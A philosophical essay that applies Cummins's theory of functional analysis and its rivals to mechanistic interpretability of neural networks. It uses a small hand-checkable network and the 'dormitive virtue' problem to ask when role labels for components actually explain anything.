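# Functional analysis and circular explanation in assigning roles to parts of neural networks

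## What it means to give a part of a neural network a role

Functional analysis explains what a system can do by naming simpler things that its parts can do and describing how the parts work together. For example, a bicycle carries its rider forward because the pedals turn a chainring, the chain passes that motion to the back wheel, and the wheel grips the road. Physiologists explain the heart this way, and in 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins based a well-known definition of "function" on the practice. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, now explain AI systems the same way. They report that one part of a language model "moves names" from an earlier point in a sentence to a later one, or that another "carries the sum" in an addition problem.

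A report of this kind gives a part of the network a role. The *containing system* is the whole network, or the larger part of it whose behaviour needs explaining. A *capacity* is something that a system or a part can do under stated conditions, such as adding two-digit numbers. A *role label* is a short name for what a part supposedly does, such as "name mover head". Some role labels summarise a real discovery about how the network works, but others may only restate what needed explaining. If "name mover" means only "the part without which the model stops producing the right name", the label doesn't explain how the model produces that name. This is easy to miss because the label sounds the same either way.

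### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. The input enters as a list of numbers, each layer turns one list into another, and the last list gives the answer. *Activations* are the numbers computed along the way, and they change with the input. *Weights* are the numbers that the layers multiply by. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A *neuron* multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total. One such rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

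Language models mostly use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (2026)), and gives each token its own list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that list. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the new state as the sum of the old state, the output of an attention block, and the output of a block of ordinary neurons. The running total at a token's position is the *residual stream*. Because the blocks add to this total rather than overwrite it, a late layer receives a sum of earlier contributions, and researchers can ask what each one added.

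An *attention head* is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block. For each token, it computes how much weight to give to other tokens, takes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to that token's stream. Ordinary neurons work on one position at a time, so information passes between positions through attention.

Neurons, heads and layers are parts that the designers laid out, but they often make poor units of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single neuron or head may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look at *directions*. The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a fixed mixture of those axes, and some directions track a recognisable quantity better than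 any one neuron does. A *component*, in the broad sense of any part of a network to which somebody gives a role, may therefore be a neuron, a head, a layer or a direction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which belong to the architecture, from a "feature", which is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. A claim about a component's role is also a hypothesis, even when the component belongs to the architecture.

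### How researchers look for a role

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A researcher can divide the network into components and then ask what each one does, or can start from a concept, such as "this sentence is true", and search for a component that matches it. Either way, the evidence comes from observing activations or changing them.

The usual tool for observing activations is the *linear probe*, a small separate model that takes a weighted sum of some activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers train it to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a verb. If the probe predicts well, the property is present at that place in the network, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this work produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain between 2016 and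 2019, and that the field still has to take care over what it infers from the mere presence of information. *Undercurrent* (2026) lists as a known pitfall that a probe may learn the task itself during training, in which case the skill belongs to the probe and not to the network.

In *ablation*, the researcher removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or overwriting it with something uninformative, and sees how the network's behaviour changes. *Activation patching* is a more delicate intervention. As *MURANO* (2026) describes it, the researcher takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the same place in a run on another input, and measures the change in the output. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one head's output from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that head was probably carrying something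 about the landmark. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), drawing on earlier methodological work, cautions that how large the effect looks depends on the choice of inputs and on the measure. Wang and colleagues used patching on the small language model GPT-2 Small to find a *circuit*, a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The behaviour was picking the right name to end a sentence, and the label "name mover" comes from that study.

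Researchers often infer what a component does from how the model's behaviour changes when they tamper with that component, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Ablation and patching both involve this inference, which is sensible and hard to avoid. It also makes it easy to describe the component in the words used for the whole model's behaviour.

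### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents a network of thirteen numbers whose every step a reader can follow. Its task comes from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs stand in the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have so far not shown that they can.

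The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, of which the first two form one pair and the last two the other. Two hidden layers of four units follow, and then a single output. With the weights multiplied out, the arithmetic is this:

```
first hidden layer    a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)      a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
                      a₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)      a₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

second hidden layer   b₁ = max(0, (a₁ + a₂) − (a₃ + a₄))
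                      b₂ = max(0, (a₃ + a₄) − (a₁ + a₂))
                      b₃ = a₁ + a₂              b₄ = a₃ + a₄

output                y = max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 0.99·b₃ − 0.99·b₄)
```

An output of zero means "same relation", and anything above zero means "not the same relation".

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches, so a₁ and a₂ are both 0. In the second pair, x₄ is larger by 1, so a₃ is 0 and a₄ is 1. The second hidden layer then holds b₁ = 0, b₂ = 1, b₃ = 0 and b₄ = 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. An output above zero means that the two pairs do not have the same relation, which is correct here because one pair matches and the other does not.

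(The minus signs in the last line matter, and at least one text version of the paper lacks them, giving +0.99 for both weights. With plus signs the network would put out 1.98 whenever both pairs mismatch, and so get four of the sixteen possible inputs of zeros and ones wrong. Related work settles the point. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, codes a larger version of the network with −0.999999 in those places, and the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give for it subtracts each pair's difference as well.)

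The units a₁ and a₂ receive only x₁ and x₂, so no change to x₃ or x₄ can affect them. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both units are at 0. If x₁ is larger, a₁ rises above 0, and if x₂ is larger, a₂ does. Two units are needed because ReLU turns every negative difference into zero, so each unit responds to a difference in only one direction. Together they indicate whether the first pair of inputs differs.

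To ablate them, set both to zero and run all sixteen inputs again. The inputs fall into four groups of four.

| First pair | Second pair | Output, intact | Answer, intact | Output, a₁ and a₂ at zero | Answer, a₁ and a₂ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | same | 0 | same |
| matches | differs | 0.01 | not the same | 0.01 | not the same |
| differs | matches | 0.01 | not the same | 0 | same |
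| differs | differs | 0 | same | 0.01 | not the same |

Ablating the two units flips the answer on eight of the sixteen inputs, exactly those in which the members of the first pair differ. On the other eight, the two units were already zero, so the ablation changed nothing. Because the intact network is always right, the ablated one is right on half the inputs, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

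Patching gives more detail. We can return to the input (1, 1, 0, 1) and replace the values of a₁ and a₂ with those they take on (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first pair differs. The network now computes with a₁ = 1 and a₄ = 1, both b₁ and b₂ fall to 0, and the output is 0, which means "same relation". That is the right answer for two mismatched pairs, though the actual input has only one. Geiger and colleagues use swaps of this kind, called interchange interventions, to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The algorithm here is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the two results.

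A probe would easily find "the first pair differs" in this network, either from the sum a₁ + a₂ or from b₃ alone. But setting b₃ and b₄ to zero changes none of the sixteen answers, although the output for "not the same relation" goes from 0.01 to 1. So a probe on b₃ would score perfectly while reading a quantity that the network does not need for these inputs. Other inputs do require b₃ and b₄. On (5, 2, 3, 1), for example, the pairs differ by 3 and by 2, and without those two units the network would wrongly classify the relations as different because the gaps are unequal.

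Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on examples of the task, researchers could not find any group of neurons that matched the variables of the three-step algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, so the components that deserved a role were directions in that space. In the hand-built network, the components are already known, so we can go straight to the question of what to say about them.

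### Two claims about the same two units

Suppose two researchers, who have both done the ablation and seen the table, write up a₁ and a₂. One writes, "They register whether the first pair differs" (the registering claim). The other writes, "They are the part that makes the network judge relations" (the judging claim).

Anyone can check the registering claim against the first layer of weights, without running the rest of the network or knowing what it is for. The claim would be false if a₁ compared x₁ with x₃. It stays true if somebody breaks the later layers. With the two plus signs in the last line of arithmetic, for example, the network no longer does its task properly, but a₁ and a₂ still register whether the first pair differs. All sixteen answers follow from the registering claim, the matching claim about a₃ and a₄, and an account of how the later units compare the two results. A reader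 who has the registering claim and knows how the comparison works can also predict which eight answers the ablation will flip.

The claim that the two units make the network judge relations rests on performance dropping to chance when they are removed. But removing a₃ and a₄ also reduces performance to chance, because it flips the answers for the eight inputs in which the second pair differs. The same happens with b₁ and b₂. Setting them to zero makes the output always zero, so the network answers "same relation" to every input and is wrong on eight of them. If a drop to chance identifies the part that makes the network judge relations, this network of thirteen numbers has three such parts.

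The values of a₁ and a₂ alone don't predict the network's answer. Of the eight inputs in which the first pair differs, four get "same relation" and four get "not the same relation", and the split is identical for the eight in which the first pair matches. The claim that these units judge relations therefore describes them by what the system that contains them does.

None of this makes the judging claim false. The network needs a₁ and a₂ for its task, which can't be said of b₃ and b₄ for these sixteen inputs, and knowing this would be useful to a researcher who wanted to disable the capacity. But explaining how the network judges relations by saying that it contains a part that makes it judge relations seems uncomfortably close to the answer of Molière's doctor, who says that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. It is therefore unclear whether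 the judging claim explains anything.

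## Cummins's definition of function and its rivals

Whether the judging claim explains anything depends partly on what it takes for a part to have a function. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that other philosophers had defined "function" badly and misdescribed functional analysis, which he considered a legitimate and distinctive way of explaining things. His own definition happens to suit interpretability research well.

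Cummins thought that nearly all earlier accounts of function took two assumptions for granted. Assumption A is that biologists name a part's function in order to explain why the part is there. Assumption B is that a part's function consists of those effects on a containing system that help the system do something or stay in some condition. Together, the assumptions lead to statements such as "vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood."

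### Why the part is there

Carl Hempel tried in 1959 to write such statements as deductions. The deduction for the heart has three premises: the animal is working adequately, it can do so only if its blood circulates, and its blood would circulate if it had a heart. The conclusion is that the animal has a heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. Changing the third premise to "its blood would circulate *only* if it had a heart" would fix the logic but make the premise false, since some vertebrates live with artificial pumps. Hempel saw the problem and rejected this change, but Ernest Nagel accepted it in 1961. He took "the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to photosynthesise" to mean that plants can't photosynthesise without chlorophyll, and replied to doubters that, as far as anyone knew, green plants can't. Cummins grants that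 this may be true of chlorophyll, but blood can circulate without a heart.

Cummins argues that Nagel's account cannot be saved by restricting it to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has interfered and circulation does require a heart. He uses his own kidneys as an example. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but in normal circumstances he could manage without it, because the right one would do the work. The left kidney becomes necessary only if something goes badly wrong with the right one and there is no kidney machine. Cummins also objects to the reply that only the pair has a function. If that were so, and scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, everything they said about the function of that organ would have been false.

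We can also give the small network from the previous section a redundant part, like a spare kidney. We add a second copy of the units a₁ and a₂ and halve the weight that every later unit gives to each copy, which leaves all sixteen outputs the same. If we then set one copy to zero, the output drops from 0.01 to 0.005 when only the first pair differs, which still means "not the same relation", and stays at 0 when both pairs differ. Removing either copy alone changes no answer, so neither is necessary. Yet each copy registers whether the first pair differs, and the network uses what each registers. Removing both changes eight answers, as before.

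Cummins's deeper objection to assumption A is that deducing a part's presence from what it does need not explain why the part is there. We can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow isn't why the building is that tall. To explain why a natural structure exists, we have to name what caused it, and a heart's pumping can't have caused the heart, because the heart has to exist before it can pump.

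The function of an artefact's part can explain why the part is there. If somebody asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "because its shadow shows the time" is a good answer, since it gives the maker's reason for putting the piece there. If the upright were instead a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and local people had told the time by it ever since, its function would still be to show the time, but that would not explain how it got there. Cummins thinks that explanations based on a maker's reason have no counterpart in biology, because nobody put chlorophyll into plants for a reason.

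Cummins also explains why assumption A seemed so natural. Biologists infer that a plant contains chlorophyll from the fact that it photosynthesizes. They can do so because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis, so the chlorophyll helps explain what the plant can do. On this view, what a part does helps explain how the system containing it behaves. An interpretability researcher who says that a head moves names is normally making this kind of claim, not explaining how the head came to exist.

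### The regress

Assumption B has a problem even without assumption A. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping is supposed to be their function. A definition of functions as effects on a containing system therefore needs a rule for which effects count. Counting only those that help maintain some condition of the system rules nothing out, because every effect does that. Cummins notes that a beating heart prevents complete silence in the circulatory system, and that having an appendix makes a person vulnerable to appendicitis.

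Hempel required that a part's function be an effect that helps keep the organism in proper working order. Cummins replies that for a thing to be in working order just means that it can perform its functions. Hempel's definition is then circular, because it defines a part's function as an effect that contributes to a *function* of the containing system.

Cummins tests this definition on the contractile vacuole, a small structure that freshwater protozoans use to expel excess water. Under the definition, expelling water is the vacuole's function only if it contributes to some function of the protozoan. If the protozoan has no function, the statement about the vacuole is mistaken. If the protozoan does have one, we must apply the definition again to the protozoan and whatever contains it, and then to whatever contains that. Either we never finish, we run out of containing systems, or we stop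 at a function that nobody has analysed.

Replacing "working order" with something that doesn't mention functions, such as life and health, avoids the circularity but excludes some real functions and includes some effects that aren't functions. In some species, including certain salmon, the sex organs kill the animal by performing their function. Adrenalin helps overweight people lose harmful fat by speeding up their metabolism, but that isn't its function.

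A better proposal is that the functions of an organism's parts are the effects that help its species survive. This handles the case of the salmon, and Cummins admits that it fits a great deal of what biologists say. But he objects that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, or even harmed them slightly, we would still say that the function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and we would still want to know how the wings do it. The proposal also doesn't explain why effects that help a species survive should be called "functions". Answering that an organism has the function of keeping its species going leaves that function unanalysed, and merely recording how biologists talk is not an analysis.

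Defining a network component's function as whatever it contributes to "what the model is for" would risk the same regress, because we would then have to explain what gives a model a purpose.

### Relating function to an analysis

Cummins starts again from *dispositions*. Sugar has a disposition to dissolve, which means that it would dissolve if put in water. He describes two ways to explain a disposition. The first is to bring it under general laws. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they weigh less than the water they displace, and Archimedes' principle and the laws of motion imply that any such object will rise.

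In the second kind of explanation, we break the disposition down into others, belonging to the same thing or to its parts, and show how exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. Cummins prefers to call dispositions "capacities" in this context, and so will we. His example is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can perform a certain task, and performing the tasks in a certain order yields the product. Each worker can also do many other things, but a worker's function on the line is the capacity we cite to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, the same capacity may matter to only one of them.

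The definition generalises this. Take a part *x* of a system *s*, and an analysis *A* that sets out to explain how *s* is able to ψ. Relative to *A*, the function of *x* in *s* is to φ if and only if

1. *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*, and
2. *A* gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how *s* can ψ, and does so partly by citing the fact that *x* can φ in *s*.

The Greek letters stand for things that the system and the part can do, such as pumping or adding.

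| Symbol | Meaning | In the body | In the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | the containing system | the circulatory system | the whole network |
| ψ | the capacity to explain | carrying food, oxygen and wastes | judging whether two pairs stand in the same relation |
| *x* | the part | the heart | units a₁ and a₂ |
| φ | what the part can do | pumping | registering whether the first pair differs |
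| *A* | the analysis | an account of how pumping moves these materials round the body | check each pair, then compare the results |

The second condition refers to a *capacity* of *s*, but neither condition refers to a function of *s*, and a system can have a capacity without having any function. For example, we can explain how a freshwater protozoan keeps from bursting by citing its vacuole's ability to expel water, without first deciding what the protozoan is for. This stops the regress. It also explains why the older definition was half right. We do need some fact about the containing system before we can say what its parts are for, and that fact is that a certain analysis explains one of the system's capacities.

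Cummins's definition also resolves the problem of the kidneys. A good account of how his body clears waste from his blood includes what his left kidney can do, because that kidney does some of the clearing, even if the right one could take over.

In Cummins's sense, a part has a function only relative to some analysis. He suggests that we rarely notice this because one analysis is usually so familiar that we don't state it. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification because everybody has circulation in mind.

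### Interesting and uninteresting analyses

Much depends on what "appropriate and adequate" means. If any true account of parts and wholes will do, then functions are everywhere. Cummins tests his definition with a deliberately silly example. Presumably, each part of the mammalian circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these produce a "circulatory noise" whose tempo can vary because the heart can beat at various rates. Does it follow that the function of the heart is to produce a throbbing sound of variable tempo?

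Cummins thinks that the story should not support such a claim, and he gives three measures of how interesting an analysis is:

- how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain;
- how different in type they are from it;
- how complex an organisation of the parts the analysis describes.

The third factor, the complexity of the organisation, increases with the other two, because a larger gap between the parts' capacities and the system's requires a more complex organisation to bridge it. The analysis of the circulatory noise explains a noise by smaller noises, which simply combine. A computer, by contrast, can solve logic problems although its parts do little more than store ones and zeros, so almost everything of interest lies in their arrangement. A person and a machine might therefore solve a problem in substantially the same way, by sharing an organisation.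 A bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds for quite different reasons, since a bell has no elaborate organisation for the synthesizer to share.

He does not draw a line between real functional analyses and sham ones. There is "no black-white distinction here", he writes, and as organisation comes to matter less, talk of functions makes less and less sense. He concedes that this may be philosophically disappointing. So even the circulatory noise is not a case of an analysis that explains literally nothing. It is a case where talk of functions is strained, and where we could use general laws instead and lose very little. (A role label that attributes to the part the very capacity we are trying to explain in the whole would score worse still, as there would be no gap to close.)

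### Too many functions, and no broken ones

Many critics have found Cummins's definition too broad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives an example from Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, so it seems to have a function under the definition, though it is odd to say that dirt has one. Ruth Millikan made a similar complaint about heart sounds. Doctors listen to them, but biologists don't count making them among the heart's functions.

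Cummins's measures of interest weaken the dirt example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the dirt's ability to block liquid is neither much simpler than the pipe's ability to control its flow nor really different in kind. The article adds that critics find the measures rather vague, and that Davies proposed in 2001 to restrict functions to parts of hierarchically organised systems.

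In his 1975 paper, Cummins allows that the heart may function as a noise-maker relative to some other explanation, such as a psychological one in which its regular thumping affects the mind. But he denies that the story about circulatory noise is enough to show that it does. His position is more careful than the one the article attributes to him, that there is no objective difference between genuine functions and other effects because researchers' interests decide which capacities need explaining. Researchers may choose which capacity to explain, but they can still be wrong about which parts contribute to it and how.

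For neural networks, I think this permissiveness is mostly harmless as long as people name the capacity being explained. A head may well contribute to finishing a sentence with the right name in one way and to closing a quotation in another. But when people call it a "name mover" without naming the capacity, readers take the label to describe what the head is for in general.

Malfunction is harder for Cummins's definition to handle. Under the definition, a part has the function of φ-ing only if it is *capable* of φ-ing. A heart too diseased to pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping and can hardly be failing at it, though a doctor would say that it is. Millikan pressed this objection, and many philosophers regard it as decisive.

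Cummins's defenders have responded to the problem of malfunction in different ways. Christopher Boorse accepts that a can opener that can't open cans does not now have the function of opening them, though that is still its typical or intended function. Davies attributes talk of malfunction to our own expectations, which we project onto the things we study. Others point out that a capacity is always a capacity under certain conditions. A failing heart can't pump efficiently as things are, but it could with medicine or surgery, and the body's ability to supply its tissues depends on that pumping just as it does in a healthy person. The original analysis still applies, and a doctor can use it to identify what to fix.

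Suppose somebody deletes the connection from x₂ to a₁ in the small network. The activations of a₁ and a₂ then no longer indicate whether the first pair differs, because a₁ rises above zero whenever x₁ does. Whether the units malfunctioned or lost their function makes no difference to a researcher who wants to know how the altered network produces its answers. Calling the change a malfunction compares the network with how it used to be or how somebody wanted it to be, and neither can be determined from the weights alone.

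### What the part was selected for

The main rival account bases the missing standard on a part's history. Larry Wright proposed a version in 1973, and Millikan and Karen Neander developed it further. In its usual biological form, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that type. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. The noise those hearts made didn't help, so it isn't a function. A diseased heart comes from the same lineage, so it still has the function of pumping but fails to perform it.

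(The name of this account can mislead. Most philosophers now call these "selected-effect functions". Cummins used "selected-effects" in 1975 for any theory based on assumption B, because every such theory has to select some of a part's effects as the ones that count. He wasn't talking about natural selection.)

The account brings back assumption A by using functions to explain why parts are there, which Cummins had already argued against. Contractile vacuoles also occur in marine protozoans, which have no excess water to expel. The vacuole's function must therefore differ between freshwater and marine protozoans, but the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same. An organism has a vacuole because it inherits a genetic plan that specifies one. Mutation alters such plans regardless of what the resulting structures would be good for. Selection can then remove organisms with bad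 plans, but in Cummins's view this explains why organisms with vacuoles still exist, not why any of them has a vacuole.

McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, thinks Cummins goes wrong here. A heart exists because its owner inherited a plan for hearts, and the pumping of earlier hearts helped that plan survive and spread. The heart's own pumping did not cause it to exist, but what a *type* of part did in the past can help explain why parts of that type exist now. McClamrock suggests, roughly, that doing F is a part's function only if its having done F helps to explain causally why it can do F today.

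This also explains why flying would remain the function of the pigeons' wings even if it stopped being useful tomorrow, since flying helped their ancestors to survive. It does not explain how wings originated. McClamrock supposes that the earliest wings spread because they regulated temperature, and that selection for movement reshaped them later.

I find this a convincing reply to the charge that what a part does can't bear on why it is there. But McClamrock agrees with Cummins that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain what a complex system can do now by citing the simpler things its parts can do. An appeal to history narrows down which of a part's contributions we should call its function, but it doesn't replace the analysis.

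### Could training do the selecting?

A trained network has a history too. During training, a program repeatedly measures how badly the network does on some examples, as a single number called the *loss*, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each weight *w*, the program works out how fast the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

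```
new w  =  old w − η × (∂L/∂w)
```

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In *stochastic* gradient descent, the program uses a fresh random sample of the training data at each step.

Several philosophers have compared training with natural selection, mostly because they want to know whether a network's internal states can represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats evolution and training as processes that determine which dispositions survive. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains why such a history matters for representation. Evolution selected certain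 neurons in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so that is what they are *supposed* to do, and firing when there is no edge counts as an error.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that mutations are random but gradient steps are not. They reply that the difference doesn't matter, because in both cases optimisation makes clear what it means to have a goal and to pursue it normally or abnormally. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection and similarly concludes that including processes with biased variation "seems to do little harm".

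Training fits the historical account better than evolution does in one respect. Cummins objected that in evolution, an organism's success or failure can't change its own genetic plan. But a network's success or failure on a batch of training examples does change its own weights. McClamrock remarked in an aside that in cases of learning or training, what a structure does might affect the structure of the same individual.

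It is much less clear that training can give functions to *components*. The loss is one number for the whole network. Every weight moved as it did because moving that way was expected to lower the loss, given all the other weights at the time, so judging by the history alone, everything has the same function of reducing the loss. To say something more specific, such as "training kept a₁ and a₂ because they register whether the first pair differs", we would have to find out what those units were doing earlier in training and how that lowered the loss, which would require a functional analysis of the network as it was then. Cummins makes the same point about biology in a footnote. We can't say what a structure contributes to survival until we know which of the organism's capacities it helps to explain.

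A language model's training history also often has more than one stage. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, and often train it further on a reward that stands in for human approval, as the 2025 paper on structural correspondences describes. A component might have gained influence in the first stage by predicting text, and survived the second for some other reason. Anyone assigning it a function based on its history has to decide which stage counts.

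A part's history may also be a poor guide to its present role. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to a single class of image, and researchers once hoped that such neurons would make networks easy to interpret. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how networks change during training, reports that later work showed this selectivity was a remnant of the early stages of training. In a well-performing network, it was a side effect of how the network had learned, so studying it would not have explained how the finished network classifies images.

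I think a historical definition of function avoids the circularity that threatens labels like "name mover" only if the question is about origins. Suppose a researcher says that a head exists in its present form because, during training, it helped the model produce the right names. That isn't circular, because earlier effects explain a later structure, and the claim could easily be false. But if the question is how the model produces the right names now, saying that training kept a head for producing them explains no more than saying that the model contains a head that produces them.

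A designer chose the small network's weights, so it has no training history. Suppose gradient descent, run on examples of the task, arrived at the same weights. On an account that derives functions from training, a₁ and a₂ would have a function only in the trained copy, unless the designer's intentions also count. Yet both networks would compute the same thing from every input, by the same steps, and the same explanation of how they do it would apply to both.

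*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) finds a related limit in theories that use selection to explain what internal states represent. These theories work well enough for mechanisms that already use such states, but when they are extended to explain how a system first came to have representations, they assume the organisation whose origin they are supposed to explain. The argument is about representation and not about functions in general, but it is a reason not to expect one appeal to history to settle several questions.

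### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanisms?

Other critics, philosophers known as mechanists, accept that functions explain what systems can do but object that Cummins stops too early. They hold that we explain a capacity by describing real parts, what those parts do, and how they fit together in space and time. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, which leave out some of the structure. Adding the missing structure produces a full mechanistic explanation. In an earlier note, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, they argued that such analyses are "elliptical", so psychology and neuroscience describe the same mechanisms.

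Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims: that functional and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of thing, that functional explanation belongs within mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory as they stand. Someone could accept the first two and still think that a sketch of the mechanism is sometimes enough.

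*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, by Weiskopf, replies to an earlier form of the criticism, from a 2007 book by Craver. Cummins allowed analyses that break a capacity of a whole system into other capacities of the same system, without mentioning any parts. For example, we might explain how a child does division by saying that the child can copy numbers, multiply and subtract, and performs these steps in a certain order. Craver worried that, unless the steps correspond to real components, such an account either redescribes what the child does or describes one way a child *might* do it.

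Weiskopf answers that we can test the account without finding the parts. We can check separately whether the child can copy and multiply, and look for evidence that the child uses those abilities to divide. Cummins himself, in a 1983 book, required researchers to justify the simpler capacities independently of the analysis that uses them. That requirement matters for neural networks whichever side is right about mechanisms, because without it anyone could "explain" a capacity by inventing smaller ones that add up to it.

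Weiskopf also describes psychological models that explain well even though some of their elements match no distinct part of the brain. One model of object recognition includes links that carry signals infinitely fast. No brain contains such links, but groups of neurons do fire in sync, and the links stand in for whatever synchronises them. In a model of categorisation, "attentional gates" make some features of an object count for more than others, but the gates need not be located at any particular place in the brain. A mechanist could reply that widely distributed processes are parts too, but Weiskopf thinks this would leave the word "mechanism" with very little meaning.

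The disagreement is easier to state precisely in interpretability research, because researchers can inspect every weight. The directions they study are often spread across many neurons, so they resemble Weiskopf's examples. But researchers can measure and overwrite the activation along a direction, and Craver treats being open to that kind of intervention as one of his tests for a real part. Researchers can therefore call a direction a component without begging the question against either side.

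The small network shows what the missing detail can be worth. The three-step analysis, in which it checks each pair and then compares the results, predicts all sixteen answers on inputs of zeros and ones. Now try the input (200, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so the three steps give "same relation". But the weights give

```
b₁ = 199     b₂ = 0     b₃ = 200     b₄ = 1
y  = 199 − 0.99 × 200 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01
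```

which means "not the same relation". When both pairs differ, the network goes wrong whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. Nothing in the three steps would lead us to expect this, and the number 199 comes straight from the weight of 0.99. (With 0.999999 instead, the ratio would have to exceed about two million.)

A mechanist can fairly say that the three-step analysis was incomplete because it left out where the capacity fails, which we could learn only from the network's structure. Weiskopf could fairly answer that the analysis explains how the network gets the right answer when it does, and that it would apply just as well to a network with different weights, or to one whose components were directions rather than neurons. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* traces the dispute to a disagreement about tasks. If we can say what a task consists of without mentioning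 any mechanism, functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation. For the small network, that means deciding whether "judging whether two pairs stand in the same relation" covers every pair of numbers or only the zeros and ones.

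## When a role defined by an effect fails to explain that effect

The joke about opium comes from *The Imaginary Invalid*, a 1673 comedy in which the characters stage a mock medical examination. The examiners ask the candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud and admit him to the profession. Taylor points out in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* that the candidate is really the play's hypochondriac.

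Serious writers of the time had the same complaint. Joseph Glanvill called the theory that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". Nicolas Malebranche observed that philosophers gave fire a separate faculty for every effect they noticed, such as drying, hardening and softening things. Interpretability researchers could easily make the same mistake. If removing one attention head makes a model worse at choosing names, closing quotations and continuing lists, they could give the head three labels and believe they had learned three things about how it works.

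### Replacing the label with its definition

Written out, the suspect explanation looks like this, where S is the containing system and ψ is the capacity to explain:

```
(1)  S does ψ because S contains x.
(2)  By definition, x is whatever makes S do ψ.
(3)  So S does ψ because S contains whatever makes S do ψ.
```

Substituting the definition of x into line 1 gives line 3, leaving only the claim that something in S makes it do ψ. Most people who ask how S does ψ already assume that much. The problem is *definitional circularity*, in which a role is defined solely by the effect it is supposed to explain.

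A substitution test can detect it. One replaces the label with its definition, removes whatever mentions ψ, and checks whether the rest helps to derive ψ. If "dormitive virtue" means "a property that causes sleep", removing "causes sleep" leaves only "a property". The modern answer, which Taylor quotes from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, is that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble some of the body's own peptides and bind to opiate receptors in the brain, causing sleep. Removing "causing sleep" from this answer still leaves a description of a substance that binds to certain receptors. Anyone who knows what those receptors do can work out that the patient will become sleepy.

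Whether the label "name mover" helps explain why the model produces the right name depends on how the label is defined. If it means "a head without which the model stops producing the right name", it restates the effect and otherwise identifies the component only as a head. A better definition is "a head that attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the current position", which describes what the head does without referring to that effect. Combined with an account of how the head finds the right name and how later layers use the copy, this definition would explain the model's answer.

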